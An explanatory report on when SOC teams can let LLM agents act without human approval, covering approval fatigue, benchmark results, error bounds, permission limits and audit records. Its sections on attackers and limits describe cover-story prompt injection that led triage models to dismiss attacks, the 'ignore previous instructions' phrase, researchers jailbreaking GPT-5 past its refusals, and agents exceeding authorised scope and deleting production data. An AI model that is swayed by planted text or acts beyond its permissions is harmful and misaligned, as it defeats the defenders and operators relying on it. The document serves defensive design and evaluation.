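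*Trusting the Tool* offers a way to reconcile the mixed findings. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with working it out alone. For example, a link that opens the forwarding rule in the mailbox log lets the analyst check one claim in seconds. A paragraph on why the login looks suspicious adds reading without giving her any evidence to check it against, even if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

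### Approval rates in a coding agent

The best measurements of people approving an agent's actions come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's figure at the time that users approved 93% of requests. By August 2026 it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

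A high approval rate doesn't prove that nobody is checking. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. A reviewer who refuses 3% at random has the same approval rate but catches only 3% of the dangerous commands. Telling the two apart requires inserting commands that a careful reviewer would refuse.

Anthropic tested human approval in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and didn't know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked it in 937 sessions (89%). Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so adding their approval to the check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

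The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but people who click quickly, and so refuse less, may also get through more requests.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that its automatic check beats manual approval, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. A SOC analyst's position also differs from a programmer's, because judging alerts is the analyst's job, while a permission request interrupts the programmer's work. The programmer knows what he asked the agent to do, but the analyst may never have heard of the employee whose account she is about to lock.

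The share of bad requests can differ even more. In the earlier account example, only 8.7% of flagged cases were real attacks, so a careful approver would refuse more than nine requests in ten, and a 97% approval rate in that SOC would be alarming. Refusing requests often might keep an analyst more alert than approving a long run of safe commands, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that.

Claude Code users are much more critical of some requests than others, and they reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. They may reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous. Still, this is some evidence that people give more thought to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

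### Someone to blame

Resilient Cyber argues that the person in the loop isn't working as a meaningful safety control. A harsher version is that approval mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

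The SOC that allows 30 seconds per request fits the description. Its approval step would stop few wrong locks, but it would put an analyst's name on those it let through. Gartner considered accountability the main obstacle to automation, and the approval step could satisfy a board that worries about it without making any action safer. Nobody appears to have measured how many companies are in this position.

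But even a poor check can be worthwhile when mistakes are very expensive. In the earlier server example, isolating a healthy production server cost $200,000 and delay in a real attack cost $100,000. At those costs, waiting for approval saves money if the approver stops just 5% of the wrong isolations and lets all the right ones through. The testers in Anthropic's experiment managed about that rate even when they were least attentive.

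An approver can do far better if the company gives her enough time and information. For a decision about a server, she might have 15 minutes, direct access to the logs, and the phone number of the person who runs it. She also needs to be able to refuse without proving that the model is wrong. If managers question every refusal but never an approval, she will learn to approve. The company can test whether she catches mistakes by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation that the software won't carry out, as Anthropic did with its testers.

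### Approval and supervision

A person can also supervise an automatic response instead of approving it first. The system then acts at once, and the person can stop or reverse the action. The two arrangements differ most when the person does nothing, because an account flagged for locking stays open if approval is required but stays locked under supervision.

Programmers tend to move from approving each action to supervising the agent as they gain experience. New Claude Code users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This shows that people become more comfortable with an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent has become safer.

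Supervision suits actions that are easy to undo, such as an account lock that an analyst can lift. It is much less suitable for isolating a production server, and Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

A supervisor can also notice patterns that analysts miss when they approve actions one at a time. Suppose the system locks 40 accounts in the Singapore office within ten minutes. If several analysts each approved a few of those locks, every case might seem plausible to them. A supervisor watching the total would suspect a large attack or a fault in the system, and could suspend further locks while finding out which.

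People who supervise automation can become inattentive too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlook problems that the system fails to flag. If the system locks an employee's account by mistake, the employee is likely to phone the help desk. But nobody calls when the system misses a thief who has access to a mailbox, so the supervisor has to look for missed attacks.

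Combining the two arrangements would cut the workload in the earlier example from 30 hours a day to less than 13. If 540 of the 600 daily recommendations are for actions that are easy to reverse, the system could carry them out under supervision. Analysts could then spend ten minutes on each of the other 60, which would take ten hours. Checking one in ten of the automatic actions afterwards, at three minutes each, would add less than three hours.

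## What evidence and limits let an organisation remove the approval step?

A company must decide which actions can run without approval and what evidence would justify that. In its later survey, Strike48 asked security and IT leaders what they would require before trusting an agent to act alone. Infosecurity Magazine lists the five most common answers, and their shares add up to 240%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one.

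| Requirement | Share | How a SOC can meet it | What it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy proven in their own environment over time | 57% | Run the model on live cases without letting it act, and compare its output with confirmed outcomes | Shows how often the model is wrong, but not why |
| Full audit trail of every action and the data behind it | 53% | Store the inputs, model version, output and action for each case | Makes the case less opaque and gives whoever answers for it something to show |
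| Technical enforcement of limits | 46% | Put permissions and checks in software that the model can't change | Limits damage |
| Precisely defined scope for each agent | 44% | Write down which alerts, accounts and actions the agent may handle | Assigns accountability if a named person signs it |
| Reliable way to undo any action | 40% | Choose reversible actions and practise reversing them | Limits damage |

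Enforced limits on a model's actions, and the ability to reverse those actions, would work just as well if nobody understood the model. They reduce the damage from a mistake but don't help anyone understand its cause.

The top five don't include a better explanation of the model's reasoning or a named person to answer for mistakes. This doesn't fit Gartner's account of the hesitation very well, although a good audit trail helps with both explanation and accountability. The ranking also depends on which options Strike48 offered.

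Tim Leehealy, Strike48's president, told Infosecurity Magazine that the models are "mature enough" and that most teams use them badly, by giving one agent a long prompt and many tools. His company sells an alternative to that approach, so his view needs checking against tests that Strike48 didn't run.

### How accurate are the models?

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on two kinds of work that junior analysts do. In the first, 11 models used forensic tools to answer 229 questions about 25 incidents, such as which address an attacker had scanned the network from. In the second, four of those models judged whether each of 135 network alerts was real or false.

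Other tests from 2026 come closer to response. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four models tools to isolate machines, block domains and reset users during a simulated attack. *SecRespond* (2026) supplied disk copies of ten compromised cloud computers and asked for a repair plan as well as findings. The two newest tests concern triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, from October, replayed four days of recorded activity that included an attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, from November, simulated the network of a very large technology company.

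| Test | Task | Models | Result | Status of the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jajodia and colleagues | Investigate 25 incidents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, the best of 11 | Every question right in 8 and 5 incidents; on average 81.7% and 80.7% of questions right | Superseded |
| Jajodia and colleagues | Judge 135 alerts | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of four | 132 and 127 right | Superseded |
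| Barnes | Contain an attack, 40 runs per model | GPT-5.2, DeepSeek 3.2, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least one wrong action in 82.5%, 65%, 57.5% and 45% of runs | Superseded |
| *SecRespond* | Investigate ten computers and plan repairs | 23 leading models | No model found and fixed everything on any computer | Mid-2026; newer models have appeared since |
| *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* | Dismiss or escalate 1,247 alerts | One model in five common designs and one new design | 40.4% to 70.2% of attack alerts missed; 3.1% with the new design | Tested in autumn 2026 |
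| *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* | Filter alerts before analysts see them | Gemini 4 behind fixed rules | 127 of 209 attacks reached analysts, with 5.8 false alarms a day | Current |

Judging one alert is evidently much easier than investigating a whole incident. GPT-5 judged almost 98% of the alerts correctly but answered every question in only a fifth of the incidents. Jajodia and colleagues found that one failure often caused others. For example, a model that couldn't extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic couldn't answer any question about that PDF.

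In the login case, the system only needs to be right that someone else is using the account before it locks it. Before it declares the incident over, it also has to find everything the attacker read, changed or installed. The agents in *SecRespond* reliably found problems that an alert had pointed to, but struggled to search a disk for intrusions that had raised no alert. A SOC could therefore reasonably let a model start containing attacks without approval long before it lets one close incidents without approval.

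Barnes found that all four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted on innocent targets as well. The best model on this measure fetched trusted evidence about the target before 54% of its containment actions. On average, GPT-5.2 took its first action at about step 4 of 15.

Those percentages can't be converted into wrong locks per alert, because every run contained a real attack and planted text meant to mislead the model, so the test didn't cover ordinary conditions. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The sample was small too, with 40 runs per model, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 45% represents 18 runs.

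Newer models would probably do better on most of these tasks. In the incident test, the older GPT-4o answered 57.9% of the questions on average, while GPT-5 answered 80.7%. But a model that analyses incidents better may still act too readily, and a SOC would have to test a current model directly to find out whether it does.

Models can also refuse tasks. GPT-5 returned policy-violation errors on some, and Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules, to make it finish them. A company can hardly rely on a jailbreak for incident response, so it should use a trial to check how often the model stops partway and what the product does then.

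### Why a benchmark score isn't a local error rate

The October test shows how much a score can depend on the choice of cases. Of the 225 attack alerts in its sample, 220 came from two detection rules that fire when a web server rejects a request. Neither rule fired on anything harmless in the sample. A playbook with the single instruction "escalate every rejected web request" would therefore have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, compared with 96.9% for the new LLM design.

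That playbook would be impractical for a SOC, because on most networks broken links and search engines cause rejected requests all day. The LLM design may well work better elsewhere. But the sample had only two alerts about an attacker gaining higher privileges and none resembling the Singapore login, so a buyer can't treat 3.1% as the share of account thefts the system would miss.

The software around the model also affects how many attacks a system catches. In one of the simulated networks in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks during triage when a simple method had grouped the alerts, and 67% when a better method had linked alerts about the same people, devices and services. The number of false alarms was the same. In the complete system, the detection software missed 82 of the 209 attacks before the model saw anything. A company with worse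 logs would miss more attacks at that stage, however good its model.

Leehealy has a valid point about how teams use the models, but a company can learn only from its own cases whether the models are good enough for its accounts.

### Building a local record

Organisations usually test the model in shadow mode, where it works on live alerts without permission to act. For the login case, the SOC gives the agent read-only access and records what it would have done with each impossible-travel alert. Analysts handle the same alerts as before, without seeing the model's recommendation first.

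The SOC then has to confirm what happened, usually by phoning the account's owner. Some thefts are only discovered later, so it is worth waiting a few weeks before counting a case as clean.

The team then counts harmful errors, which it should define before looking at the results. These include locking out an employee who really was in Singapore and locking the wrong person's account, but not a badly worded summary of a correct lock. The team should count missed thefts separately, because among thousands of harmless alerts they would barely change a single accuracy figure.

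Suppose the model recommends 300 locks and every one proves right. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If the rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance of n correct locks in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the record:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, so a system that performs 100 such actions a day could still average one mistake a day.

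| Clean cases, with no errors | Error rate could still be | Wrong actions at 100 a day | Time to collect at five cases a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | about 10% | 10 a day | 6 days |
| 300 | about 1% | 1 a day | 2 months |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 every ten days | 20 months |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 every hundred days | 16 years |

A single error among the 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the SOC would need roughly 475 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%.

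The acceptable error rate depends on how much a mistake costs compared with a delay. With the costs used earlier, locking an ordinary account is worthwhile even if most locks are wrong, so a bound of 1% is far stricter than those costs require. But employees might not tolerate that many wrong locks, and a CISO who has promised the board that they are rare needs the 1% bound.

The n in the formula must be the number of locks the model recommended. A vendor that reports "no errors in 10,000 alerts" may be including 9,990 alerts on which the model recommended nothing. GPT-5 recognised all 80 harmless alerts in the two sets that Jajodia and colleagues used, but by the same formula its error rate on such alerts could be up to 3.75%. In a queue with 9,990 harmless alerts, that could mean about 375 false alarms.

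Missed attacks are harder to count because attacks are rare. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 alerts were real. If the SOC checks 300 of the roughly 9,900 alerts the model dismissed and finds no attack, up to 1% of the dismissed alerts could still be attacks. That would be 99 missed attacks, nearly ten times as many as the whole queue contained, so the SOC has learned almost nothing. It learns more by testing the model on confirmed thefts from its own history. If it has 30 and the model catches them all, the miss rate is probably below 10%. Colleagues can add test cases by simulating attacks, though they will mostly use techniques they already know.

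### Attackers, rare cases and updates

The formula assumes that cases are independent and come from the same conditions in which the model will later operate. Real alerts don't always meet these assumptions. If the company changes its VPN provider and 200 employees appear to move to another country in one morning, the SOC receives 200 alerts with the same cause, which together provide only about one new piece of evidence.

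Attackers also choose their methods deliberately, and one who finds something that fools the model can use it every time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested this with a second LLM in the attacker's role. That LLM wrote text into fields an attacker controls, such as a command line or the reason given for an access request, and tried again when given only the triage model's verdict.

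After one attempt, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a smaller and older model, dismissed 22% of the attacks it would otherwise have kept, and within eight attempts it dismissed 56%. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after one attempt and no more after four. Direct commands such as "ignore previous instructions" hardly worked on either model. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as a claim that a debugging tool was authorised for an urgent repair. The thief in the finance employee's mailbox could similarly name his forwarding rule "Travel copy, approved by IT".

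An attacker may also want the system to act, because someone who can trigger a lock can shut out the people trying to stop him. In Barnes's test, when planted text fitted its context, the model used a name or address from it in one of its own commands in 15% to 25% of runs, depending on the model.

Rare cases are a problem even without a clever attacker. In the November simulation, the complete system detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the kinds its rules had been tuned on, but only 14 of 81 attacks (17%) of other kinds. Three hundred clean cases from an ordinary quarter may include none of those other kinds.

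The same study shows how little a short record without losses proves. In the first three simulated networks, 25 detected attacks depended on Gemini 4's verdict, and the model lost none of them. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a loss rate of up to 12%, and the same system lost four attacks on three new networks.

A track record also applies only to one version of the model, with one set of instructions, tools and data connections. If the vendor replaces the model, the SOC can rerun its stored cases and check whether the recommendations change. Because this can't reveal new mistakes in situations the stored cases don't cover, a further period in shadow mode is sensible before the system acts alone again. The contract should require the vendor to announce such changes in advance.

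Vendors retire models, which limits how much evidence anyone can collect about each one. Two of the 11 models in the study by Jajodia and colleagues had been withdrawn by October 2025, before the study came out. At five cases a day, a SOC needs 20 months to support an error rate of 0.1%, and the vendor may well have retired the model by then.

### Limits the model can't override

Because the record will always be incomplete, the company also has to limit the damage a mistake can do. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never lock an administrator", is a weak restriction because the model may misread it or follow an attacker's text instead. A permission system is more reliable because it blocks the command whatever the model writes.

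In 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which agents exceeded the scope their operators had authorised, including some that reached outside systems during security tests. The same year, an agent deleted PocketOS's production data in nine seconds, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. None of these agents was a SOC product responding to an alert. But no supervisor can step in within nine seconds, and an account without permission to delete the database would have prevented the loss.

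*PocketAgents* (2026) describes one way to build such a boundary. An agent investigates and submits a structured report. A separate file, the manifest, lists what the agent may request in its reports. Ordinary software with fixed rules checks the report against the manifest before any action is taken, and a stored trace records the outcome, even when the investigation fails.

In the login case, the model would submit a request to lock account 4711 without ever holding a password for the system that controls accounts. The software would check whether the account belongs to an administrator, whether the device really is missing from the register, and how many accounts the system has locked in the past hour. If any check failed, the request would go to an analyst.

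A cap on how many accounts the system can lock is especially useful against a fault that repeats. If the cap is ten accounts an hour and a bad update makes the system flag every account, it locks out ten people before the cap takes effect, rather than the whole company.

Fixed rules can also keep the most serious cases away from the model. In the November simulation, the rules sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts. Those alerts covered 102 of the 127 detected attacks, so the model's mistakes could affect only the other 25.

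A model-written confidence score is a poor limit. The study's author, Jérémy Canale, also trained a small triage model, and its answers all came with a confidence score of 90% because every training example had contained that number. A rule that required 90% confidence let everything through. If a vendor's product acts only above a certain confidence level, the buyer should ask where the score comes from and check it against their own cases.

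Such limits are still uncommon in research. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers published up to March 2026 and concludes that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with limited authority or behaviour that can be audited. Commercial products may be further ahead, and a buyer can check during a trial by asking the agent to do something it shouldn't be able to do.

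Limits don't improve the decisions an agent makes within them, so an agent allowed to lock ten ordinary accounts an hour can still lock the wrong ones.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* describes it as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on AI agents, with 30 pages and more than 100 recommendations. The guidance covers all kinds of agents, not just those in a SOC.

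The agencies advise organisations to start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and extend an agent's work step by step. Until standards mature, they want plans to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (Biometric Update, *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*). They call human oversight an essential prerequisite. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Τα AI agents μπαίνουν στο επίκεντρο των κανόνων κυβερνοασφάλειας* (2026), the guidance requires human approval for high-impact actions and recommends giving each agent its own verified identity and temporary credentials.

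On this reading, a SOC may remove the approval step for ending a session but should keep it for isolating a production server. Biometric Update also reports a stricter recommendation, that organisations should ideally use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that investigates the Singapore login reads sign-in records and a finance employee's mailbox settings, which are sensitive even if it then only ends a session. Taken literally, the advice would rule out most SOC agents, including those that only recommend actions.

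The agencies probably didn't intend that. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) accepts that agents can automate repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks, and much first-level SOC work fits that description. A CISO can treat the stricter sentence as a reason to give the agent only the data the task needs.

The guidance also tells organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all. ITPro quotes its advice to look at a "full spectrum of solutions" for repetitive tasks, including some that may carry less risk. This is good advice for part of the login case, because a playbook could end the session without an LLM.

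The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) has also issued guidance on how the agentic "harness", the software around a model that passes it data and carries out its commands, affects security, governance and operational risk. A SOC would put the account check and the hourly cap in the harness.

### A policy for the login case

The following policy lets the system act alone within set limits. The numbers are illustrative, and a company would set its own.

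| Action | Evidence required | Approval | Limits enforced by software | How to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End all sessions and require a new login with a second proof of identity | Impossible travel and an unregistered device | None | Once an hour per account | The employee logs in again |
| Lock an ordinary account | The same, plus a new rule forwarding mail to an outside address | None | No administrators or protected accounts; ten locks an hour | The help desk checks her identity and unlocks the account within 15 minutes |
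| Lock an administrator's account | The same as for an ordinary account | An analyst on duty; a second analyst if the first doesn't answer in ten minutes | The software refuses the command without a recorded approval | A second administrator restores access |

If the finance employee really is in Singapore with a new phone, the system ends her sessions and she loses two minutes logging in again with her second proof of identity. If a thief has her password and has set up the forwarding rule, the system also locks the account. Before locking it, the system checks the device register for the new device and the mailbox log for the rule, so a device or rule that the model invented can't cause a lock.

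At worst for her, she created the rule herself to read her mail on a private account while travelling. The lock is then a mistake, and how much it matters depends on the help desk. If she normally releases payments, the company might put her on the protected list on days when a payment run is due.

An attacker can do more harm with a stolen administrator account than with an ordinary one, which is a reason to lock it faster. But a mistaken lock could shut out the person who would repair the damage, and an attacker might trigger one for that reason. Automatically ending the account's sessions gives the analyst on duty some time to decide whether to lock it.

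Missing data should stop the automatic lock. In the October triage test, four of the five common designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned nothing. The models treated an empty result as evidence that the activity was harmless, although it showed only that one search had found nothing. If the device register is offline, the policy should send the case to an analyst.

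The company can introduce the policy in stages:

1. The system runs in shadow mode until it has recommended about 300 locks, which takes two months at five a day.
2. It ends sessions automatically, while analysts still approve every lock.
3. It locks ordinary accounts in one department, and an analyst reviews each lock within 15 minutes.
4. It does so across the company, and analysts review a sample.

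Returning to an earlier stage should be easier than advancing to the next. The CISO might decide beforehand that the system returns to stage two after three wrong locks in a day or any change of model. She signs the policy before the first automatic lock, so it is clear who is responsible for the decision.

Before stage three, the help desk should run timed drills in unlocking accounts, at an inconvenient hour. At least one emergency account must stay outside the system's reach, or a fault could lock out everyone who can reverse it. Unlocking an account limits how long a disruption lasts, but it doesn't undo consequences such as a missed payment deadline.

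### What the audit record contains

If the employee complains or a regulator asks, the company has to reconstruct the case. The audit record for her account might contain these fields.

| Field | Entry in the login case |
| --- | --- |
| Times | Alert, recommendation, action, review and reversal, each to the second |
| Trigger | The impossible-travel alert and the version of the detection rule |
| Evidence | Every query the agent ran and what came back, including searches that failed or found nothing |
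| Model | Name, version and settings, and the version of its instructions |
| Output | Findings, stated reasons and recommended action, word for word |
| Policy check | The rule that allowed the lock, the result of each check, and the locks already used that hour |
| Authority | The person who signed the policy and, for an administrator's account, the analyst who approved the lock |
| Action | The exact command, the account it affected, the credentials used, and whether it succeeded |
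| Reversal | Who unlocked the account, when and why |
| Confirmed outcome | Theft or mistake, and how the SOC found out |

If analysts fill in the last field for every lock, the company can use the audit record to recalculate its error rate each month without another trial. Otherwise, the record will show everything the system did but not how often it was right.

The evidence should include searches that returned nothing, because they may explain a wrong dismissal better than anything the model found. It should also include the model's stated reasons, but only as claims about the case.

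The agent must not be able to edit the record. InfoCom reports that the Five Eyes agencies warn that a malfunctioning or compromised agent could change access rights or delete audit traces. The redesigned system in the October test writes its evidence to an append-only ledger, and a SOC can do the same by sending each entry to storage where the agent has no delete permission. The records also contain employees' personal data, so the company has to decide who may read them and how long to keep them.

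### Systems already in use

The closest example to the login policy is an LLM application for triaging impossible-travel alerts, which one CISO described to Thurner and colleagues. The interview includes no error rate and no mention of an automatic lock, but it shows that a very large organisation trusts an LLM to make the interpretation a lock would depend on. An engineer in the same study was sceptical of going further and said, "as of today I don't see fully automated handling."

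Microsoft's automatic attack disruption goes further in the action it takes but relies less on LLMs. Microsoft introduced this feature of its Defender products in 2022, before its first LLM product for security. It can disable a user's account or cut a computer off from others without waiting for approval. Customers can exclude particular accounts, and administrators can undo the actions. Microsoft says the feature acts only on high-confidence detections of an attack under way, but this description is not an independent measurement.

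The feature combines signals from several Microsoft products with conventional machine learning, so customers who accept its actions might not accept the same ones from an LLM. Still, it shows that many of the limits in the login policy are ordinary product features. A company that already uses it could first let an LLM investigate the cases that fall below Microsoft's threshold, without permission to act, and count how many of the locks it recommends turn out to be right.
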